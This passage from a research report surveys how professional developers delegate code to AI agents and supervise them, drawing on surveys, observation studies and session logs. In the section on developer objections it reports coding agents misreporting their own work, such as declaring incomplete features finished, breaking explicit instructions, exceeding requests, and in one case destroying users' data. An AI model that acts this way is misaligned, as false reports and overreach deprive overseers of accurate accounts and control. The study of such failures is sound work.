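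Answers could overlap. The hybrid programmer who corrected one line of the LLM's password-reset function could reasonably say that AI generated it or that he wrote it with assistance. Strictly, no agent was involved, because he used a chat window. He also has to decide whether "percentage of the code" refers to lines or to something like features, and then remember a whole month of work. Scaled down to total 100%, the averages would be about 42%, 34% and 24%, but nobody can remember their work that precisely.

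Other surveys give different shares. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of the code developers commit, and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. Sonar sells code-verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the second figure. A personal blog post, *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), reports that 7,258 web developers in the State of AI survey put the AI-generated share at about 56% on average, up from 28% a year earlier. JetBrains found a similar share among developers who mainly use JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual web languages, with agents writing 54–55% of their code. It is somewhat reassuring that two surveys of similar developers roughly agree, but both rely on memory, a problem researchers can avoid by measuring the shares from recorded work.

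The summer figures are probably already too low. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents*, which uses the same survey, reports that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, up from 18% in January 2026. Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same period.

### How one question produced three groups

JetBrains also looked for types of developer in the answers. It used cluster analysis, a family of methods for sorting similar cases together. The version it chose, called Ward's method, works as follows:

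1. Each developer becomes a set of three numbers, the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Someone whose agents wrote 81–99% of the code, with 1–20% in each of the other categories, becomes (90, 10.5, 10.5).
2. The three numbers serve as a position in space, so that the computer can measure how far apart any two developers are. A colleague at (70.5, 30.5, 10.5) is about 28 points away from the first developer. One at (10.5, 30.5, 70.5) is about 102 points away.
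3. Every developer starts as a group of one. The computer then merges two groups at a time, always choosing the merger that adds the least to the spread inside the groups. Developers with similar answers therefore end up together early.
4. The analyst picks a point at which to stop merging and describes each remaining group by its averages.

JetBrains settled on three groups. The shares of developers add up to 101% because of rounding.

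| Group | Share of developers | Code fully by agents | Code with AI assistance | Code without AI | Who could be in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% | Prompt-only programmers, and people who review everything their agents write |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% | Mostly hybrid programmers, some of whom may leave the agents' share unread |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% | Hybrid programmers who mostly write by hand, and people who refuse AI |

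This procedure always produces groups, even if the data contain none. If you ran it on the heights of 15,000 adults and stopped at three groups, you would get short, medium and tall people, although height varies continuously. Developers may vary continuously too, from those who delegate nearly everything to those who delegate almost nothing. JetBrains does not say how clear the gaps between its groups are, or why it chose three.

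The share of developers who count as agentic coders depends on the method. It is about 22% if agents must write over 80% of a developer's code, or 31% by clustering, and neither figure is wrong. The three groups are a convenient summary of the answers, but treating them as three kinds of people would be a mistake. Agents fully wrote about 40% of the AI-assisted coders' code, so these developers delegated some tasks to AI and shared others with it, as one would expect if Sanfilippo's categories describe tasks better than programmers.

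### Who wrote the code is not who read it

Sanfilippo separated programmers partly by whether they inspect the code, but the JetBrains question covers only who produced it. Developers who never open a file and those who read every changed line could both be counted as agentic coders. So could Sanfilippo, who was still reading all the AI-generated code for Redis that July. The 31% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the share of developers who do most of their paid work by prompting alone. It also leaves out hobby projects, where Karpathy thought vibe coding belonged.

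The manual coders are an even worse match for the people who refuse AI. On average, agents wrote a tenth of their code and AI helped with another quarter. JetBrains reports from the same survey that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Even if the remaining 10% were all manual coders, they would account for less than half of the manual coders. Most manual coders must therefore use an agent every week and still write most of their code themselves. That makes them hybrid programmers in this report's terms, provided they read the agent's output.

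A question in DORA's *Survey Questions* comes closer to Sanfilippo's division. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asked people how often they used AI in each of four modes: code completion, chat, "collaborative" work on broad changes, and an agent mode in which AI runs in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". The answers distinguish chat from unattended agents, but they don't show whether anyone reads the changes afterwards.

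### Seniority, language and region

In JetBrains' survey, senior developers delegated more of their coding to agents than juniors did. About a quarter of seniors had agents write over 80% of their code, while juniors leaned towards AI-assisted work. This fits what Sanfilippo and McCreary say, that long experience lets them direct an agent and fix its mistakes. But seniors may also get different tasks or better tools, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The result is still evidence against the idea that delegation is mainly a shortcut for people who can't program.

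The share of code written by agents also varies by programming language. It was highest among developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, who reported 54–55%, followed by Java and Python developers at 48–51%. C and C++ developers delegated least and wrote 38% of their code without AI. JetBrains does not explain the difference, but caution may be a reason, since C and C++ are often used for operating systems, databases and devices, where a small memory-handling fault can do serious damage. Sanfilippo writes mainly in C, so his conversion is unusual among fellow C programmers.

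The regional differences are larger. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers had agents write over 80% of their code, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. Programming language, seniority and choice of tools could each explain part of this gap. JetBrains reports each comparison separately, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain among developers who match on all three.

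Recruitment may contribute as well. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* describes an earlier JetBrains survey of over 10,000 developers in January 2026. JetBrains advertised it on Instagram in most countries and on the question-and-answer site Zhihu in China, and about 16% of the responses came from the company's own research panel. The advertisements did not mention AI, to avoid attracting enthusiasts or sceptics, and mostly left out the JetBrains name. For the summer survey, JetBrains set quotas by region and weighted answers so that the sample would better match the world's developers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its products. Weighting can correct for having too many JetBrains customers, but not for an unknown difference between developers who finish a survey and those who ignore it.

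JetBrains has an interest in the outcome because it sells its own coding agent, Junie, and software for managing other companies' agents. This worries me less than it would if the results favored its products. JetBrains found that only about 9% of developers used its AI products at work, far fewer than used Claude Code.

A developer's main AI tool is only a rough guide to how much of their code is written by agents. Among developers who mainly used Codex, 42% had agents write over 80% of their code, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 28% for the AI code editor Cursor. Only about half of the heavy users of Claude Code and Codex were agentic coders, so a study that identifies prompt-only programmers by their tools will include many people who also write code themselves.

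### Daily agents, with somebody watching

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found much lower use of agents. It sells advertising, a knowledge product for companies, and licences that let AI developers use its data. Its post *Agents on a leash* compares a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other working professionals with the site's 2025 annual survey. Daily use of agents at work had risen from 14% to 37%, and use at any frequency from 31% to 59%. The post's text and chart agree on the 59% but conflict elsewhere. For example, recent use of GitHub Copilot is 61% in the text and 41% in the chart's description.

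A few weeks later JetBrains found daily use of 68%. Stack Overflow also surveyed students, executives and academic researchers, but that explains little of the gap, because daily use among its full-stack developers (who work on both the visible and the server side of a program) was only 40%. Recruitment is a more likely cause. Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. If the April survey reached people the same way, it probably missed many heavy AI users, who have less reason to visit. In the 2026 annual survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Both companies found steep growth, but neither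 percentage is a reliable estimate for all programmers.

Stack Overflow's April survey is more useful on supervision, which JetBrains didn't ask about. In it, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval. Of those who described their setup, 69% used a single agent. These results suggest that unattended teams of agents, like the one at StrongDM, were rare in the spring of 2026. They are weaker evidence that programmers read the code, since someone can approve a change without reading it.

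The annual survey, published in October 2026, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among people who used AI, 66% used coding agents and 63% used chatbots, so at least 29% used both. AI users most often generated code in areas they already knew (67%), where they are best placed to notice a mistake. Only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot software that customers were already using.

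When Stack Overflow (2026) asked respondents how far they trusted AI output, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks that included important decisions. One would expect these attitudes from hybrid programmers, but prompt-only programmers could also have chosen the first answer, since they check their work by running it, which is an easy way to verify a web page.

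### Non-users and refusers

The share of programmers who use no AI has fallen quickly. In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), use of AI tools rises from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so the share not using them falls from 56% to 21%. Our World in Data has a version of this series for professional developers that runs to 2026, but the 2026 figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones. Through 2025, Stack Overflow asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked whether they used AI tools or agents in their "role at work" and gave them a list of tools to tick, so a developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could now count as a user. The definition of a professional also changed, from someone who called themselves a developer by profession to someone who creates code as a primary part of their job.

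Other estimates vary even more. The market research firm SlashData found that 12% of professional developers did not engage with AI at all in the first quarter of 2026, half the share of a year earlier. It defines engagement broadly and includes developers who build AI models. The most recent figure, from JetBrains' annual report of 27 November 2026, is that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. The report had 28,945 respondents. The 96% figure is taken from a short AI-generated summary, DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), but the summary's figures for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot match those JetBrains published.

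| Survey | Date | Who was left without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, annual | 2025 | 21% did not use AI tools |
| JetBrains, January survey | January 2026 | 10% did not regularly use an AI tool for coding at work |
| SlashData | January–March 2026 | 12% did not engage with AI in any way |
| Stack Overflow, April survey | April 2026 | 21% used neither agents nor other AI |
| DoNews on JetBrains' annual report | November 2026 | 4% used no AI tool at work |

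Stack Overflow's April survey reports a rise in the share of respondents who use no AI, from 14% in 2025 to 21%, but the answer options probably explain most of it. The question was about agents, and people could also answer that they did not use them but planned to. In 2025, 17% chose that answer, presumably including some who used no AI at all, compared with only 4% in April 2026. The 14% therefore probably understated the share of non-users in 2025. When the annual survey asked separately about AI tools that year, 21% of respondents were non-users, the same as the April figure.

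None of these figures separates developers who refuse to use AI from those who don't use it for other reasons, such as an employer's ban, work where it doesn't help, or not having tried it. The nearest substitute is a Stack Overflow question about attitudes towards AI tools. Of the 14,428 people who answered, 6.9% felt very unfavourable and another 14.6% somewhat unfavourable. But people can dislike a tool and still use it, as Brett did for more than a year after managers required it. Many of the 6.9% may also be unhappy users, because non-users seem to have mostly skipped these questions or not received them. On the related question about trust, only 0.5% picked the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI.

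The share of developers who refuse to use AI at work can't be higher than the share who don't use it there. The latest figures for non-use range from 4% to 21%, and there are many possible reasons for not using AI, so refusers are probably fewer than one in ten professional developers. Some developers, by contrast, are now unwilling to work without AI even for an experiment. Refusal may be more common among volunteers on open-source projects, which have some of the strictest bans on AI, but surveys of paid work include these volunteers only if they also program for a living.

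## How developers supervise coding agents

Most respondents to Stack Overflow's April survey made agents ask for approval, but it didn't show how they decided whether to give it. Researchers have watched developers work, interviewed them and analysed their session logs to find out what they do between giving an agent a task and accepting the result.

### From the plan to the finished change

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents, mostly Claude Code and Codex, for about 40 minutes on their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers adapted an older account of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, and arrived at seven stages, which come down to five steps. For the web shop's password reset, they might go like this:

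1. **Plan.** The developer writes down what she wants, what the agent must leave alone and how she will judge the result. The link must expire after an hour, the email must go through the shop's existing module, and the login page must not change. She may ask the agent to criticise the plan, and revise it several times.
2. **Monitor or wait.** While the agent works, she reads its commands and changes as they appear, or does something else. One participant sometimes watched YouTube. If she sees that the agent has badly misunderstood the job, she interrupts it and goes back to the plan.
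3. **Review.** She reads the changed lines, runs the tests and tries the feature.
4. **Correct.** She tells the agent what to change, or changes it herself if that is quicker, and then reviews the result again.
5. **Update the instructions.** If the mistake is likely to recur, she can add a rule to the agent's file of lasting instructions.

Developers still need to review an agent's work even when it follows a detailed plan. One participant explained that a plan leaves out some of what the developer intends, so the agent guesses, and the developer sees those guesses only at review.

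*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes much the same steps, based on accounts from 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and several split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. These developers rarely watched an agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result. This could be tedious because an agent that fixed one fault might also change something else, so they had to review the code again.

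They also took shortcuts. Some assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that passing tests proved the code was correct. Others skimmed the code, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That counts as hybrid programming, but reading code is a weak check if the reader can't tell good code from bad.

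### Approving actions and reading code

An agent's actions need supervision too, because a command can delete customer data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 how they supervised both code and actions. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents generated. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as opening a file of secrets or running a destructive command, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

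Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that repeated requests may wear down attention, or that these developers prefer to watch the agent and step in.

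Developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or made changes beyond the request (51%). Fewer (34%) mentioned a risky command.

Many respondents shared Sanfilippo's complaint about volume, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

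The survey is also some evidence against the idea that Sanfilippo's groups describe tasks better than they describe people. Respondents rated how much freedom they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. This suggests that some developers generally delegate more than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 70%, part of which may reflect developers supervising some of their own tasks more closely than others. The activities were also broad, since "testing" could mean testing a weekend game or a bank's payment system.

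These findings are all self-reported. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions and rejected most of the others because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

### How 13 professionals worked

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues surveyed 99 developers and observed 13 others, who had three to 25 years' experience. They watched each of the 13 work for 45 minutes between August and October 2025, then interviewed them. These developers chose their own tasks and mostly used Cursor or Claude Code, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

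Twelve of the 13 came through the researchers' networks. For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of the 249 who responded, 99 had enough experience and gave usable answers. The researchers sought people who were positive about AI because they wanted to learn how such people use agents, so their results can't show how common these habits are among programmers in general.

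Eleven of the 13 developers were planning or building new features, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. Two plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median was about two steps per prompt. One developer wanted users to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. He listed three steps in his prompt (store the score, respond to the number keys, show the score on screen) and told the agent to do only the first.

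Nine developers, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and did not necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and checked what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project. The paper's title slightly oversimplifies these results. If the three doing unfamiliar work left most of the code unread, they were closer to prompt-only than to hybrid programming, even though they actively supervised the agent.

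The survey respondents described in their own words which tasks suited agents, and the researchers counted how many people mentioned each task:

| Task | Called it suitable | Called it unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
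| High-level plans, such as a program's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Producing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |

A password reset has features of both suitable and unsuitable tasks for agents. It is a routine feature that an agent could build from a clear plan, but it also has to fit the existing login code and prevent unauthorized access. These opinions date from 2025, and newer models may be able to handle some of the tasks considered unsuitable then.

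Huang and colleagues give four reasons why these developers avoided vibe coding:

- They valued principles of software engineering that are hard to get an agent to follow fully.
- They were building production software for real users and clients, not throwaway projects.
- They often had fixed requirements and knew the code well, which left little to explore. An agent without their background knowledge needed frustrating rounds of correction.
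- In a field they did not know, a failed solution by the agent could take a long time to put right.

Better models could weaken every reason to read the code except the need to protect users, and developers might meet that need by checking the software in another way.

The researchers did not score anyone's code, so they can't say whether the nine developers who reviewed every change ended up with better programs than the three who may not have. One developer said that agents had helped him move a program to React, a widely used framework for web pages, in three days instead of about two weeks, and that he didn't think anyone had found a bug since, but the researchers had only his account as evidence.

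### What developers object to

Session logs record developers' exchanges with agents directly, so they don't depend on memory. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The sessions ran from September 2024 to April 2026, and the developers had made their logs public, some through the SWE-chat collection. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find these conflicts and discard any that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 conflicts. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

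The researchers sorted the conflicts into seven categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because one conflict could belong to several.

| What the agent did | Share of conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
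| Misreported its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete when part of it was missing |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong answer |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed outdated settings for faults in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Changed a slide's layout when asked to explain it |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used syntax that the computer's command line did not accept |

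Planning might have prevented some of the misread requests, since the developer had left out something important in 44% of them. Failures to follow instructions made up 49% of conflicts with command-line agents and 32% of those with agents in code editors, while faulty code made up 8% and 23%, respectively. People may use the two kinds of tool for different work, so the tools may not explain these differences.

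A developer discovered one of the false reports by trying the feature. The developer had asked an agent to go through a task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked, and the agent replied that all ten items were in place. When the developer then tried to add an extra IP address (a device's address on a network), it caused an error because the database had no column to store it in. A prompt-only programmer would have tried the feature too, but someone who read the code might have found the fault earlier by noticing that the program used a column that nothing had created.

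The researchers in this study counted only conflicts that drew an objection from the developer, so one of their main results is less informative than it looks. Only 9% of the conflicts had a visible resolution. The agent fixed 91% of these after the developer pushed back and only 3% on its own. But the count leaves out mistakes that the agent repaired before anyone complained, as well as faults that developers quietly fixed or never noticed.

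About 90% of the conflicts only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. About 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 conflicts did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed existing users' data. These severity ratings are rough, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' judgement only 64% of the time.

Conflicts per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents not following instructions or misreporting their work. This is a problem for programmers who accept work based on an agent's closing summary, because the summary itself may be wrong.

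### What changes with experience

Anthropic can see far more sessions than outside researchers can, but it also sells Claude Code, the tool it studied. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of the tool in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

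Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that 57% of respondents watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

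At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they disliked. Automatic mode is now the default in the terminal, so today's beginners may behave quite differently.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since fewer interruptions make its product more convenient. But the survey by Wu and colleagues gives independent reason to doubt that developers pay much attention to approval requests.

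Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This split matches Sanfilippo's later advice to control the ideas and leave the code to the agent, though the percentages don't measure how much of the code people read.

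Claude also read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that particular task. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the script had to enforce. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. After adjustment for the type and value of the work, novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others.

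Knowing the subject seemed to matter more than programming for a living. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had reached their goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's own confirmation. The small gap seems to count against Sanfilippo's claim that his method's advantage depended on the human being a good coder. But a trained programmer's advantage might lie in maintainability or security, which this measure barely captures.

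The link between expertise and success may also partly result from how the two were measured. Claude rated expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify. Someone who asks for tests looks more expert and is also more likely to end up with passing tests in the transcript, even if the program is no better.

### Supervision and the quality of the code

These studies are good evidence that many experienced developers plan, limit and correct an agent's work, and that the work needs plenty of correction. None of the studies compares supervised code with unsupervised code. Even if the researchers had scored the programs, a simple comparison could mislead, because developers who review every line may be working on harder or riskier software.

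Catching a mistake does not prove that supervision improved the code. In 91% of the conflicts that Tang and colleagues found, including the missing database column, the log does not show whether anyone solved the problem. Automatic tests or a second agent might also have caught some of the same faults without a person. Corrections can cause problems too. Park and colleagues quote a developer on Reddit who found that over long sessions of repeated fixes, an agent began to build on its own earlier assumptions and drifted from the task.

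To measure what supervision adds, researchers would have to give the same agent similar tasks and randomly choose which results a person reads and corrects. Judges would then have to compare the finished code without knowing which programs a person had reviewed.

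## Session logs comparing delegated, shared and human-written code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of session logs from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed an open-source tool from the company Entire. The tool records each exchange with a coding agent and links it to the commits that followed. The collection covers three ways of working, but nobody assigned the programmers to one.

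The second version of the data, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in over 700 repositories, going back to January. The first version, from April, had almost 6,000 sessions and just over 200 repositories. About 85% of the April data came from Claude Code, and the rest came from agents such as OpenCode, Gemini CLI and Cursor. Before April, Entire's tool did not always record which model an agent was using, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on the model.

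The programmers in these logs are early adopters of a new tool who work publicly, and their habits may differ from those of programmers inside companies. According to Entire, the tool saves a permanent record only when somebody commits. The logs therefore miss many failures, such as programs that never worked and were deleted before a commit, which makes all three ways of working look more successful than they were.

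### How the tool credits each line

The tool compares snapshots of the project's files. Entire's *Core concepts* gives an example of a commit in which the agent wrote 146 of 200 lines. The password reset could produce those numbers like this:

1. The developer writes 30 lines. Just before the agent starts, the tool credits her with everything that has changed since its last snapshot.
2. The agent adds 150 lines, and the tool takes another snapshot.
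3. She rewrites four of the agent's lines and adds 20 of her own.
4. She commits the change. The tool credits 146 lines to the agent and 54 to her, and adds a note to the commit message: "73% agent (146/200 lines)".

The tool can detect that the files changed between two agent runs, but not how she made the changes. If she copied in a library or pasted a function from a chat window, those lines would presumably count as hers. Code that Sanfilippo moved over under his golden rule could therefore register as entirely human-written. The tool also doesn't record reading, so the count is the same whether she studies and approves all 150 of the agent's lines or never opens the file.

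The counting also changed partway through the study. On 13 April, Entire (2026) announced that it had fixed "attribution inflation from intermediate commits", but didn't explain whose share had been too high or by how much. Some early sessions may therefore be in the wrong category.

The tool also cannot reliably track a line after the commit. Entire warns that attribution of individual lines becomes less reliable when developers combine commits, resolve conflicts by hand or move code around. SWE-chat is therefore better suited to studying how code enters a project than how easy that code is to maintain a year later.

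### What the three modes contain

Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by the share of committed lines that the agent wrote. They call a session "human-only" if that share is zero, "vibe coding" if it is at least 99%, and "collaborative" if it is in between.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 22.7% of sessions | 25.0% |
| Collaborative | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| Vibe coding | 40.8% | 41.1% |

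The overall shares barely changed as the collection tripled in size, but vibe coding rose over time, from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in the most recent months. Some of that increase may come from new users, and some from existing users delegating more.

SWE-chat has no non-AI group, because it logged only sessions that involved a coding agent. In the human-only sessions, people used the agent to explain code, hunt for bugs or handle version control, and committed only lines credited to themselves. NLnet Labs' rules, which let contributors analyse code with an LLM but not write it with one, would produce sessions of this kind. Other people may have asked for code, disliked it and written their own. Most of the human-only sessions probably count as hybrid programming under this report's definitions.

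The vibe coding category includes both prompt-only programmers and people who read all the code. If a developer reviews every line and tells the agent what to fix, the agent still writes 100% of the commit. If she fixes one line of a 50-line change herself, the agent's share falls to 98% and the session counts as collaborative. The classification therefore depends on who typed the correction, which has little to do with how carefully anyone checked the code.

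Some evidence suggests that many of these users were paying attention. In the April data, an LLM classified the user as an "expert nitpicker", someone who keeps a steady goal and gives precise technical corrections, in 47% of vibe coding sessions. The model that assigned these labels agreed with human judges only 69% of the time in the later validation. The label also doesn't prove that users read the code, since someone can describe a misplaced button precisely after looking only at the screen.

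Collaborative sessions most resemble hybrid programming because both the person and the agent wrote code. Even in these sessions, someone could write half of a feature carefully and accept the agent's half without reading it.

### Why sessions look more divided than months

In about two thirds of the sessions in SWE-chat, the agent wrote either none of the committed code or virtually all of it. In JetBrains' survey, by contrast, the largest group of developers mixed AI and manual coding. Both results could be accurate even for the same people, because the survey asked about a whole month, which could include sessions of both kinds.

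Suppose two programmers each have 20 sessions in a month and commit 100 lines in each session. The first delegates ten features completely and writes the other ten by hand, using the agent only to answer questions. The second splits the work evenly with the agent in every session.

| | Vibe coding sessions | Collaborative sessions | Human-only sessions | Agent's share of the month's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
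| First programmer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Second programmer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose an agent generated half of each of two programmers' code last month. The first programmer wrote all the code in some sessions and delegated all of it in others, while the second shared the code with the agent in every session. A survey asking what percentage of their code an agent generated would not show this difference, because both would answer 50%.

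Session counts can also mislead because they don't measure how much code each session produces. If the first programmer's delegated sessions produce 300 lines each and her hand-written ones still produce 100, the agent writes 3,000 of her 4,000 lines, or 75%, but vibe coding remains half of her sessions.

The split in SWE-chat could mean that programmers choose a way of working to suit each task, or that half of them always delegate and the other half never do. To tell which, researchers would need to follow each user across sessions. Baumann and colleagues did something similar for the behavioural labels. They gave each user the label that fitted most of that person's sessions, and it matched 74.5% of sessions. This suggests that people have fairly stable habits in how they give instructions. It doesn't show whether they delegate consistently, because someone can be equally fussy about code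 they delegate and code they write.

### Code kept, cost and time

The table's figures for cost, time and the share of code kept come from the April version, and its pushback figures come from the September version. The security rates come from both.

| Outcome | Data | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code that reached the commit | April | None, by definition | 38% | 59% |
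| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | April | $0.07 | $0.05 | $0.13 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | April | 8.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| Turns in which the user pushed back | September | About 46% | About 46% | About 46% |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | April | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Security findings introduced per 1,000 added lines | September | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
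| Expected findings in 10,000 added lines | September | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

To measure how much code people kept, Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order and labelled every line it produced. For example, if an agent writes 120 lines, replaces 20 of them itself, and 60 of the remaining 100 reach the commit, then half of its output was kept. Across the collaborative and vibe coding sessions in April, people kept 44% of the agent's output. Most of the rest was code the person decided not to commit.

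The researchers point out that the higher share for vibe coding could mean that the agents did better work or that people checked it less. The definition of vibe coding also contributes to the higher share. A session no longer counts as vibe coding when somebody replaces a good part of the agent's code with their own, so the category tends to lose the sessions where the person disagreed most with the agent.

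Collaborative sessions did better than both alternatives on cost and time. The September version reports the same advantage over vibe coding, which used roughly three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per committed line. This is weaker evidence for Sanfilippo's claim about the middle group than it appears, because the cost covers only the AI, while the number of lines includes those the person wrote. If an agent does ten cents' worth of work and produces 100 lines, the cost is $0.10 per 100 lines. If the programmer then writes another 100 lines by hand, the cost falls to $0.05 per 100, although the agent did the same work.

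The time figures are similarly flawed because they leave out breaks of more than two minutes and anything the programmer did before or after the session. If a programmer spends an hour writing code on her own and ten minutes with an agent, the figures count all the lines but only the ten minutes. The data therefore don't show that sharing the work takes less of a person's time.

The difference in cost is also small in dollars. At these median rates, 10,000 lines would cost $13 by vibe coding and $5 by collaboration. If vibe coding saved a professional even an hour, that hour would be worth much more than the extra $8.

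All of these comparisons leave out about half the data, because sessions and commits often don't correspond one to one. One long session can lead to several commits, and Entire describes cases where several sessions contribute to a single commit. The researchers could match only 47.7% of the September sessions clearly enough to calculate the results, down from 48.6% in April.

Programmers pushed back about equally often in every mode. Pushback includes telling the agent that it changed the wrong file, rejecting its work, and reporting that something still doesn't run. It also includes changing one's mind, so it is a loose measure of the agent's mistakes. Frontend work, on the parts of a program that users see, drew some of the most pushback, at 74%, which makes sense because it is easy to see when a page looks wrong.

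No difference in pushback appeared between the modes, but labeling errors could have hidden a small one. The LLM that identified pushback agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, a real difference of 20 percentage points between two modes would appear as about 12. Still, people who had agents write everything clearly didn't accept the first answer every time.

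### Does vibe coding introduce more security faults?

Baumann and colleagues looked for security faults with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that searches code for risky patterns. They ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted only the new warnings in files the commit had changed.

In one Python example from the data, an agent built a shell command by inserting text that a user could control. An attacker could add a second command to that text, such as one that deletes files. The standard fix is to pass the text separately, so the computer treats it as data and never runs it.

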